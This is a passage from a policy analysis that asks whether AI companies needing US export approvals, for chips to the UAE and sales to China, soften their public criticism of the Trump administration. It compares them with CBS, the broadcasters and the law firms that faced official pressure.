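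They also looked at exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department handled these under an inspector general's oversight, and donations had no relationship with approval. Both programmes ran under the same president, so oversight may explain the different results, although the products and applicants also differed. Commerce also licenses AI chip exports, but with little court review, so the tariff findings give AI companies only limited reassurance that donations don't affect licensing.

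However, Fotak and colleagues studied companies' donations, not their statements, and did not test whether companies later changed what they said. Companies that give to Democrats may also differ from other applicants in ways that the data do not capture. The study covers one administration and has no data on private contacts with officials. It supports the premise that officials may use discretionary approvals to reward supporters and punish opponents, but it does not show whether companies respond by speaking less.

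### Paramount's merger and *60 Minutes*

In 2024 Paramount, which owns the television network CBS, agreed to an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. The deal needed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, to approve the transfer of CBS's station licences. In October 2024 Donald Trump sued CBS over a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president. CBS had broadcast different parts of one answer on two programmes, which Trump alleged was deceptive editing. He later raised his claim to $20 billion. CBS said the suit had no merit.

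In January 2025 the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived a complaint about the interview that his predecessor had dismissed. In April the programme's executive producer, Bill Owens, resigned, saying he could no longer make independent decisions. The correspondent Scott Pelley then told viewers that Paramount, which needed the administration's approval for its merger, had begun to supervise the programme's content in new ways but had not blocked any story.

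Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit in early July for $16 million, most of it for his future presidential library, and did not apologise. Skydance then promised the FCC that it would appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and would have no diversity programmes. The FCC approved the transfer two to one on 24 July.

Paramount said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the merger. George Cheeks, one of its chief executives, told shareholders that companies often settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation. Carr also denied a connection, but he welcomed Skydance's promise of changes at CBS. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against approval, accused Paramount of capitulating.

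The settlement came three weeks before the approval, which looks suspicious but doesn't prove that one was exchanged for the other. Pelley's account is better evidence of anticipatory restraint because it describes closer supervision of journalists while the application was pending. But no stories were blocked, so the supervision may have changed little of what viewers saw. Skydance's commitments don't require inferring an unspoken bargain, because the company made them in writing to the agency reviewing its deal.

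### Broadcasters and Jimmy Kimmel

The broadcasters' dispute with Carr moved much faster. On 15 September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel said on his ABC talk show that Trump's supporters were trying to portray the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as anything but one of their own. Two days later Carr criticised the remarks on a podcast, said broadcasters could act "the easy way or the hard way", and encouraged local stations to stop carrying the show.

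Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates, announced within hours that it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it that evening. Sinclair, another large station owner, dropped it too. A month earlier, Nexstar had agreed to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. The purchase needed the FCC's approval and relief from a limit on how much of the national audience one company's stations may reach.

Nexstar called Kimmel's remarks offensive and said its executives had made the decision without any contact with the FCC. ABC's owner, Disney, said it wanted to avoid inflaming a tense moment. Carr, the FCC's chairman, later denied threatening the companies' licences and blamed the suspension on Kimmel's ratings. His podcast remarks were still jawboning, and Nexstar could tell from them what he wanted without a private call from the FCC.

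Disney brought Kimmel back on 23 September, after public protests and calls for a boycott. Nexstar and Sinclair restored the show three days later. Nexstar still needed approval for its Tegna deal, but that did not keep Kimmel off its stations once viewers, advertisers and Disney were pressing for his return. Sinclair is a weaker test of dependence because its owners have long supported conservative causes, and political affinity may explain its decision.

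### The law firms that settled and those that sued

In March and April 2025, Trump signed executive orders against five large law firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders directed agencies to suspend lawyers' security clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and review government contracts held by the firms' clients. The firms needed relief from these penalties, not a new approval. The White House objected largely to advocacy, including work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and ties to lawyers who had investigated Trump. Trump said the firms had engaged in harmful conduct and discriminatory diversity practices.

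Paul Weiss reached an agreement six days after Trump's order against the firm, promising $40 million of free legal work for causes that the administration also supported. Trump withdrew the order the next day. The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that the order could have destroyed the firm, because clients feared being associated with it and rival firms were trying to take its clients and lawyers. He denied that the administration would choose the firm's cases.

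Eight other firms made agreements similar to Paul Weiss's without facing an order, bringing the total promised to $940 million. This fits the theory that punishing one target warns others. But the federal employment regulator was already scrutinising several of these firms over their diversity programmes, so they weren't responding only to what had happened to Paul Weiss.

The other four firms named in the orders sued, and by the end of June four federal judges had ruled for them. The government appealed. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the twenty largest by revenue did. The largest firms may have had the most to lose, partly because their corporate clients also need things from the government. It is harder to tell whether the firms that settled now avoid cases against the administration, since outsiders rarely learn which clients a firm has turned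 away.

### Quieter chief executives

Research on corporate silence in Trump's second term is still mostly descriptive. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the business professor Carmel studied about 200 leading US chief executives and found that most stayed publicly neutral about him, many for fear of retaliation. Malay Mail (2026) reported in January that several corporate governance experts saw a similar fear behind the mild criticism some executives were offering.

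Officials have also given companies more reason to think that they track their political support. Quartz describes a White House list, which Axios first reported in August 2025, that graded 553 companies and trade groups on how visibly they had backed the president's domestic policy bill. Aides said they would consult it when a company called for help. But the list covered support for only one bill, and its existence does not show that any company lost an approval because of a low grade.

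When Darren Woods of Exxon Mobil and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan criticised the administration, they limited their remarks to Venezuela and the Federal Reserve, where their companies had interests, according to Malay Mail. Even limited criticism carried a risk, as Trump said he was inclined to keep Exxon out of Venezuela after Woods told a White House meeting that the country was "uninvestable" without major changes. If AI companies behave similarly, they will object more readily to export rules that hurt their own sales than to policies that mainly affect public safety.

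Companies also have reasons to stay quiet that have little to do with approvals. According to an interview on Alabama Public Radio (2025), Bud Light and Target had lost business to conservative boycotts before Trump's re-election, and he then amplified a retreat already under way. Fortune (2026) argued that companies once faced pressure to speak mainly from progressive activists and employees, so taking a progressive position carried little risk. In Morning Consult's *The Rules of Corporate Political Engagement in 2026*, a survey of 2,002 US adults, 49% wanted companies to stick to their lane.

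Whether a company appears to have softened its speech also depends on the starting date of the comparison. In *Partisan Corporate Speech*, Cassidy and Kempf (2025) used automated text analysis to show that partisan language from companies rose sharply between 2012 and 2022, mostly because companies adopted more Democratic-leaning language. A company that returned to its 2012 habits would look frightened if its speech were compared only with what it said in 2022. The same problem arises with AI companies, because the comparison usually starts in 2023, when their leaders were unusually vocal about regulation.

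Companies can also be criticized for staying silent. Research described by Knowledge at Wharton suggests that this happens mainly when the public expects a company to speak, as people might expect of a lab that has long warned about the dangers of AI. Being friendly to the White House can also hurt a company when political power shifts. Semafor's *Corporate America’s Trump bet at risk as Democrats threaten probes* describes Democrats threatening to investigate companies that aligned themselves with the administration.

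Companies respond to these pressures differently. An article from Cambridge University Press introducing *Corporate Power and the Politics of Change* (2026) describes some companies withdrawing from public issues while others continue to act with less publicity. The Week's *Leadership* reports the journalist Harry McCracken's view that technology chief executives stay friendly with Trump because he supports their push to develop AI. They may be offering friendliness in exchange for that support, or they may simply agree with him on the policy that matters most to them.

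### How far AI companies resemble them

Media companies sell speech, whereas AI labs mostly do not sell their opinions about policy. In Argentina, Di Tella and Franceschelli calculated that, if their estimates were causal, a newspaper that gave up one front page on corruption would need about 1.15 million pesos of advertising in return and would lose about 2.07 million pesos in sales. Saved printing costs might cover the gap between the two. A lab that drops a criticism from a comment letter loses almost no sales, so it should take less to persuade a lab to hold back, unless its customers or staff value its candour.

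Officials may also care less about restraint from AI companies than from newspapers. A front-page corruption story can lose a government votes, while few voters read a company's comments on export controls. Officials have more to gain from a lab's silence when its warnings could turn Congress or the public against their policy. Prominent chief executives are therefore a more likely source of pressure than technical submissions.

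Newspapers in Argentina gave scandals less space but did not delay reporting them. An AI lab might similarly keep its formal position on regulation but mention it less often or move it further down a document. Counting reversals of position would miss this. But labs publish far fewer policy statements than newspapers publish front pages, so a real change in emphasis may be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

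A parent company's interests can affect what a company says as much as the company's own interests do. CBS journalists came under pressure while their parent company was seeking approval for a merger. Google DeepMind and xAI also belong to larger groups with other business before the government, so a parent company might restrain what a lab says even if the lab itself needed no approval.

In the Kimmel and law-firm cases, officials publicly said what they objected to, so these cases are better evidence of how companies respond to open pressure than of an unstated bargain. The law firms that sued also had signed orders that named them and gave reasons, so they could argue in court that the government was punishing protected speech. A lab whose export licence is merely delayed has no such document.

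## Licences to send AI chips to the Gulf

Permission to send advanced chips to the Gulf can be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, so if needing approval makes companies hold back criticism, this is one of the most likely places to see it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best-documented case, because US companies generally needed a licence to send advanced chips there from 2023 until July 2026.

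### From application to shipment

The exporter applies for the licence. This may be Nvidia, selling to a buyer in the Gulf, or a cloud company such as Microsoft, shipping chips to its own data centre. BIS normally refers the application to the Defense, State and Energy Departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees and can in principle reach the president. The Export Administration Regulations allow 90 days for the whole review, not counting time BIS spends checking the buyer or waiting for assurances from a foreign government. Getting a licence for the UAE could take months and often involved delays, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

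The main worry about exporting AI chips is that they, or the computing power they provide, will end up serving China. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) expected licences for the UAE to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel, require auditable records and give the US a right to inspect. Officials also consider foreign policy, which gives them more discretion. In its July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register), BIS said it would judge new applicants case by case on US national security and foreign policy interests, including their compliance record. That test is broad enough to include a foreign government's investments in the US or its help in a war.

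A licence application can stall because departments disagree, a buyer looks risky or two governments are still negotiating. Once BIS approves a licence, the exporter has to meet the licence's conditions, file a record of each shipment and keep the paperwork for five years. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities to stop chips from being diverted.

### The diffusion rule

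In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of some advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* describes three tiers of countries: some had unlimited access to chips, middle-tier countries such as the Gulf states had limited access, and countries of concern had none. Companies could get around the national limits by making security commitments, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg report from October 2025. The rule would have restricted sales to the Gulf, but also set out in advance how a company could sell more.

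Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the decision followed protests from industry and US allies. The administration argued that blanket restrictions could push other countries towards Chinese suppliers.

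However, the announcement did not remove the worldwide licence requirement from the regulations. BIS enforced it only for certain destinations and for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they operated. The destinations numbered about 40, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The UAE was among them, so exporters still needed a licence to ship there. For most other countries, exporters were relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement.

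This confused companies. Mondaq warned that they might accidentally break the law, because BIS had not suspended an older licence requirement for sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that those sales still needed a licence. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a decision on the policy by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion, although that office cannot make BIS enforce anything. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule.

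BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. In the 18 months between the promise not to enforce it and its rescission, companies depended on officials keeping that promise as well as on their licences. But the promise covered exporters in general, so officials could not easily use it to favour one company unless they enforced the rule selectively.

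### The UAE's wait for chips

The UAE began pressing for more US chips under President Biden, whose officials feared that China would get access to them. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, which had past ties to the Chinese firm Huawei. According to Chavez, the two companies signed a binding security agreement with input from both governments, and G42 removed its Huawei equipment. In September 2024 the Biden administration approved chips for a facility in the UAE that Microsoft would operate. Officials were attaching security conditions to Gulf chips before Trump returned to office.

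The Trump administration wanted to export far more. The two governments announced a framework during the president's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, under which the US planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. An earlier plan was for about 100,000 a year. They also announced Stargate UAE, a ten-square-mile campus that G42 would fund and build. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank joined the first phase, a one-gigawatt data centre designed for about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The full campus could reach five gigawatts.

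In return, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years and to match the value of the chips it received with investment. Months then passed without licences. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," he said. A US official told Bloomberg that Commerce had approved the first Nvidia licences after the UAE made concrete plans for matching investment. Later licences would depend partly on how those plans developed.

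The table lists the main decisions. The Microsoft figure comes from the Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), and the November 2025 figures come from Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026).

| Date | Decision | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US and UAE announce a framework | Up to 500,000 chips a year planned, a fifth for G42 |
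| September 2025 | Commerce approves Microsoft's licences | More than 60,000 Nvidia chips |
| October 2025 | Bloomberg reports the first Nvidia licences of Trump's second term | Several billion dollars' worth, none for G42 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce authorises sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips each |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS exempts approved recipients in the UAE from licensing | No numerical limit |

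The September and October entries may describe the same licences, since Semafor also called Microsoft's licences the first under Trump. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of the annual number the framework had envisaged for the company. The UAE's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) attributed the November decision to sustained talks between the governments and pointed to the country's investments in American data centres and energy.

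The delay probably had causes besides investment. Some US officials thought the framework lacked detailed security conditions, and some thought the US had received too little in return for raising the number of chips. US companies had limited influence over either problem. Microsoft could improve its own security, but it couldn't decide how much the UAE would invest in the US.

### The July 2026 rule

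On 10 July 2026, BIS replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a list. The rule took effect the same day. BIS did not ask for public comment because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual procedure. It classed the rule as "not significant" for regulatory review and expected it to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. Industry analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the wider access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

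The rule moved the UAE into a group of close US partners but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips. It then exempted shipments if the final recipient and every end user were on the approved-entity list, which covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027; and
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries, with no end date.

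BIS did not explain how it chose the eight US companies. Others can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS also said it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that is not on the list.

The terms for G42 and Core42 are less clear. BIS said in its explanation of the rule that they would have to apply to keep their status if they had not become US companies by 6 April 2027. But under a note in the list, their approval expires on that date unless BIS announces otherwise, and the note does not mention becoming a US company. Egan, Leiter and colleagues give the deadline as 10 April in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, but the date in the rule is 6 April.

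*Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a requirement and did not know how G42 could meet it. Registering in a US state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to American investors. In July 2026, people familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned. By November, the company would say only that it already had substantial US ties and would follow the law. US ownership could hurt G42's business of offering governments computing power under their own legal control, because American law enforcement can use a warrant to get a US company's data anywhere in the world.

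This uncertainty also matters to OpenAI. Its own place on the list has no end date, but it is a tenant on a campus that G42 is funding and building. If G42 lost access to chips, the project could suffer even if OpenAI had done nothing to offend officials.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's support for US security interests, including the American operation against Iran, and its commitment to preventing misuse of US technology. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to the Wall Street Journal. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure.

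Some experts found these reasons inadequate. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE's help against Iran did not show that it could keep a data centre secure. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it unclear what the US had received in return. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* pointed to the Gulf states' ties to China and the danger of drone strikes. EnterpriseAM reported that the war damaged two Amazon data centre zones in the UAE in March 2026. Gulf sites may therefore be worth less to AI companies than they seemed in 2025.

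### Anthropic's absence from the list

Anthropic is not on the approved-entity list. The rule took effect only ten days after Commerce lifted its export controls on two Anthropic models, but that timing does not establish that BIS refused Anthropic approval. The rule does not name unsuccessful applicants, and it is unknown whether Anthropic applied or planned a site in the UAE.

Anthropic may not have needed to apply. It rents most of its computing power, and three of its suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are on the list. By November 2025, Microsoft was using chips in the UAE to offer customers models including Anthropic's. EnterpriseAM found that Anthropic's share-sale filing of October 2026 mentioned the Gulf only in a notice about where its securities could be marketed. That makes a large UAE project at the time less likely, but it doesn't rule out an earlier plan or a rejected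 application.

The list also omits Nvidia and Cisco, both partners in Stargate UAE, so BIS was evidently not trying to name every US company with business there. Refusing Anthropic a licence while approving one for a similar company that had criticised the administration less would be better evidence of retaliation.

### What officials asked for

The documented conditions for sending AI chips to the Gulf covered investment, security and, for G42, American ownership, but not what AI companies said about safety or regulation. The UAE had to provide the investment, so a US lab had little reason to think that praising the White House would settle that part of the negotiation.

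That is only weak evidence against an implicit bargain, since nobody would write its terms down. But the talks over investment and security are enough to explain the delays, so any evidence that companies held back has to come from what they said while they were waiting.

In 2025 Smith warned the administration that overly strict controls on AI chips could push allies towards Chinese technology, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor cited. Microsoft still received its licences that September. This is only a mild test of whether dependence on approvals softens what companies say, because Trump's own officials made the same argument against the diffusion rule and Microsoft stood to gain from looser controls. Criticising the administration's approach to AI safety would have been riskier.

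### World Liberty Financial

Critics of the UAE's chip access have focused on money paid to the president's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42 and led the country's campaign for chips. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, the firm whose applications BIS promised to review favourably, also used a World Liberty digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

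Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule. At a House hearing on 14 July, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, also a Democrat, told Kessler that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Kessler replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives, and he defended the rule as one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

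The payment came before the approvals, so it could have influenced them, but the UAE had been seeking chips since the Biden administration and later gave military help to the US. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that closer defence ties and a compliance system more familiar to Washington help explain why the UAE gained broader access than Saudi Arabia.

Even if the critics are right, the favour would have gone to a foreign investor in return for money. That would make it more plausible that officials use approvals for private ends, but it would not show that they expect AI companies to stay silent. The US companies on the list benefit from the rule, so they have a reason to avoid this controversy. Avoiding it may be harder in 2027, because Democrats said before winning Congress that they would investigate whether the investment had shaped chip approvals.

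### From granting access to removing it

Before the July rule, the eight US companies could not ship chips while an application went unanswered. They can now keep shipping until BIS acts against them, so officials can no longer penalise them simply by not answering. G42 and Core42, however, will lose their status in April 2027 if nobody acts. Saudi Arabia's Humain still depends on a licence, which officials can revoke for a particular product or user.

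BIS could remove a company from the list by amending the rule, again without public comment. But it would presumably have to publish the change, which is harder to pass off as routine than a slow review. The company would also have a document to challenge, like the law firms that sued over Trump's executive orders, even if courts have little power over export controls.

Removal from the list may be less likely than a delayed licence but more damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before a lab was on the list, criticism would have cut its chance of a $2 billion licence by two percentage points, an expected loss of $40 million. Once the lab is on the list, the same criticism might raise its risk of removal by only half a point. If access is still worth $2 billion, the expected loss falls to $10 million. But if the lab has since built a $10 billion business in the UAE that needs new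 chips every few years, the expected loss is $50 million. A secure place on the list could therefore make a company more cautious as its investment grows.

The November 2026 rule left this system in place. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that exporters still need a licence for the UAE unless a transaction involves only approved entities. BIS also added a worldwide licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company on the UAE list could still need a licence if it served Chinese customers on that scale, because being listed does not override such restrictions. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed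 the writing of the rule, so companies may have to consider officials outside BIS as well.

The same rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but in those countries BIS exempted chips going to any company headquartered in the US, provided the exporter reports them. Anthropic therefore qualifies without an official naming it. BIS may have had good reasons to be more selective in the UAE, where it was dealing with a few large projects and had particular worries about China. But a list of named companies lets officials include one US lab and leave out another, which they can't do under an exemption for all US companies.

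## Chip sales to China and the split between labs and chipmakers

Chipmakers and many of their largest customers wanted the US government to let more chips into the Gulf, but they disagree about China. Nvidia wants to sell chips there, while Anthropic has repeatedly asked the government to stop such sales, even when the White House was moving towards allowing them. Chip exports are therefore a test of whether a lab that depends on the administration will contradict it in public.

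### Who gains from selling to China

China once accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reports. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also has an interest in selling to China, though on a smaller scale.

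An American lab may gain when China can't buy chips, because its Chinese competitors have fewer to train models with and, if chips are scarce, more are left for American buyers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, made the argument about scarcity in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. He said that since 2022 customers had wanted more Nvidia chips than its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, could make, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for buyers elsewhere. Nvidia replied that the H20, a weaker chip it designed for China, was a different product from those it sells to American companies. That answers Allen's argument only if making H20s doesn't use capacity that could have made the better chips.

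Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power. Like the labs, they want priority access to chips, but they also want to install those chips in data centres around the world. They can therefore favour strict rules for China while opposing limits on exports to friendlier countries.

### The diffusion rule and the March 2025 submissions

Companies had to take sides on the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025. Nvidia immediately said the rule "threatens to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide", according to GZERO Media. Microsoft was milder at first. In January it was confident it could comply fully, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025).

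On 27 February, five weeks after Trump took office, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attacked the rule in a blog post titled *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He praised Vice President Vance's call for lighter regulation and argued that the rule undermined two of Trump's priorities, American leadership in AI and a smaller trade deficit. Smith wanted to drop the quantity limits but keep the security standards, according to WorldECR's *Microsoft warns AI export controls threaten US leadership* (2025).

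Microsoft spoke mildly about the rule while the Biden administration, which wrote it, was in office, and sharply once a new administration might drop it. Its statements were consistent, because a company can comply with a rule it dislikes. The change in tone could reflect restraint under Biden, or Microsoft may have waited until it had a chance of winning.

In March 2025, Google and other companies answered the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) reports that Google accepted the diffusion rule's security goals but objected to its "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers." In its own summary, Google asked for export controls that protect national security but let American companies sell AI services abroad.

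OpenAI took a middle position. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed keeping the rule's three tiers of countries but moving many more into the top tier and removing national limits on computing power. The second tier would contain only countries that had failed to stop chips from being diverted. He wanted to keep strict controls on China, and suggested that the government could extend them to chips needed to run models on a large scale and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This description fits the H20, though he named no chip.

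Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to control exports of the H20 specifically. It explained that the chip was worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but excelled at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in large amounts. Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. It asked the administration to lower the diffusion rule's limit on orders without review, which was about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, for buyers in middle-tier countries. It also asked for more money for BIS to enforce the rules.

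In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of the H20 chip to China. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, Anthropic applauded the decision and urged officials to keep the diffusion rule in force while they revised it, arguing that a delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Anthropic also acknowledged that a chip shortage was constraining American labs, which made its commercial interest plain. It publicised its position the next day in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025).

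An Nvidia spokesperson responded that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to a news report reposted by Times of Ahmedabad (2025). Two weeks after Anthropic's comment, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

Anthropic's wording moved slightly towards the administration between March and April. In March it had presented agreements between governments as a condition for risky countries. In April it also described them as a way for middle-tier countries to obtain more chips, and suggested aligning the agreements with Trump's America First Investment Policy. In both documents, it credited his first administration with starting the controls. But Anthropic kept its main demands, and lobbyists routinely flatter whoever is in office. OpenAI's submission, for example, opened with a quotation from Trump.

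### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

After the diffusion rule, the dispute moved to Congress. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Chipmakers would have had to offer advanced chips to American companies before getting a licence to sell them to China and certain other countries. They could still have exported whatever American buyers turned down, provided they did not offer foreign customers better prices.

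Nvidia said the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition worldwide. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, while Meta and Google had taken no public position by November 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* and The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, both citing the Wall Street Journal. Some White House officials were sceptical, arguing that the Commerce Department already had the powers it needed.

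Congress left the measure out of the 2025 defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with the White House's support. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

The table shows what each company wanted in 2025.

| Company | Date | Position | Commercial interest |
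|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | January to November | Against the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act | Sales to China and elsewhere |
| AMD | August | Accepted a revenue-sharing arrangement to sell a weaker chip to China | Sales to China |
| Anthropic | March to December | For the diffusion rule, the GAIN AI Act and tighter controls on China | More chips for US labs; weaker Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI | March | For strict controls on China, with fewer limits on other countries | Sites and customers abroad; weaker Chinese competitors |
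| Microsoft | February and November | Against the diffusion rule's quantity limits; for the GAIN AI Act | Data centres abroad; priority for scarce chips |
| Google | March and November | Against the diffusion rule's burdens; no public position on the GAIN AI Act | Cloud sales abroad; its own chips make it less reliant on Nvidia |
| Amazon | November | For the GAIN AI Act | Priority for scarce chips |
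| Meta | November | No public position on the GAIN AI Act | Chips for its own data centres |

Microsoft and Amazon both needed government approvals and still backed a bill that the White House helped to defeat. Microsoft had received its licences for the UAE only that September and would need more chips there. Eight months after the two companies' support became public, BIS put both on the approved-entity list for the UAE. Evidently they did not lose their access for supporting the bill, although the White House may have cared little about a bill that failed.

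Meta's silence is harder to explain by commercial interest, because it buys large numbers of Nvidia chips and would also have gained from priority. It may have wanted to avoid offending the White House or, just as plausibly, Nvidia, which allocates scarce chips among its customers.

### Licences that came with a payment

The administration reversed its H20 restriction in July 2025, after Huang visited the White House, according to Windows Central (2025). In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that AMD would do the same for its MI308 chip. He said he had asked Huang for 20% and they had settled on 15%.

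Lawyers raised two objections to the payments. The first was that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the services the exporter used, and a percentage of revenue looks similar. The second was that the Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for processing licence applications. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, so the payment was not a tax. The companies best placed to challenge it in court were the ones that wanted the licences. Keeping 85% of the revenue was better for them than making no sales, so ordinary profit is enough to explain a decision not to sue, though it may look like anticipatory restraint.

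In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. An expert at a briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described the H200 as six times better than the best chip then available to China. BIS formalised the change in January 2026, when it began reviewing licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

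This time the government collected its share as an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they go to the US for inspection, where the 25% is due, before continuing to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* explains that the detour is meant to make the payment lawful. Critics can still argue that a duty aimed at chips bound for foreign customers is in effect an export tax.

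The January rule also gave supporters of the GAIN AI Act some of what they wanted. Exporters had to certify that there was enough supply in the US and that production for China would not take factory capacity from American customers, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. BIS would judge whether exporters met these conditions, whereas the bill would have given American buyers a right to the chips.

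Kessler, of BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang had long argued that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. On that view, selling an older chip keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slows the growth of local suppliers such as Huawei. The argument is serious, and a lab could come to believe it without pressure from the White House.

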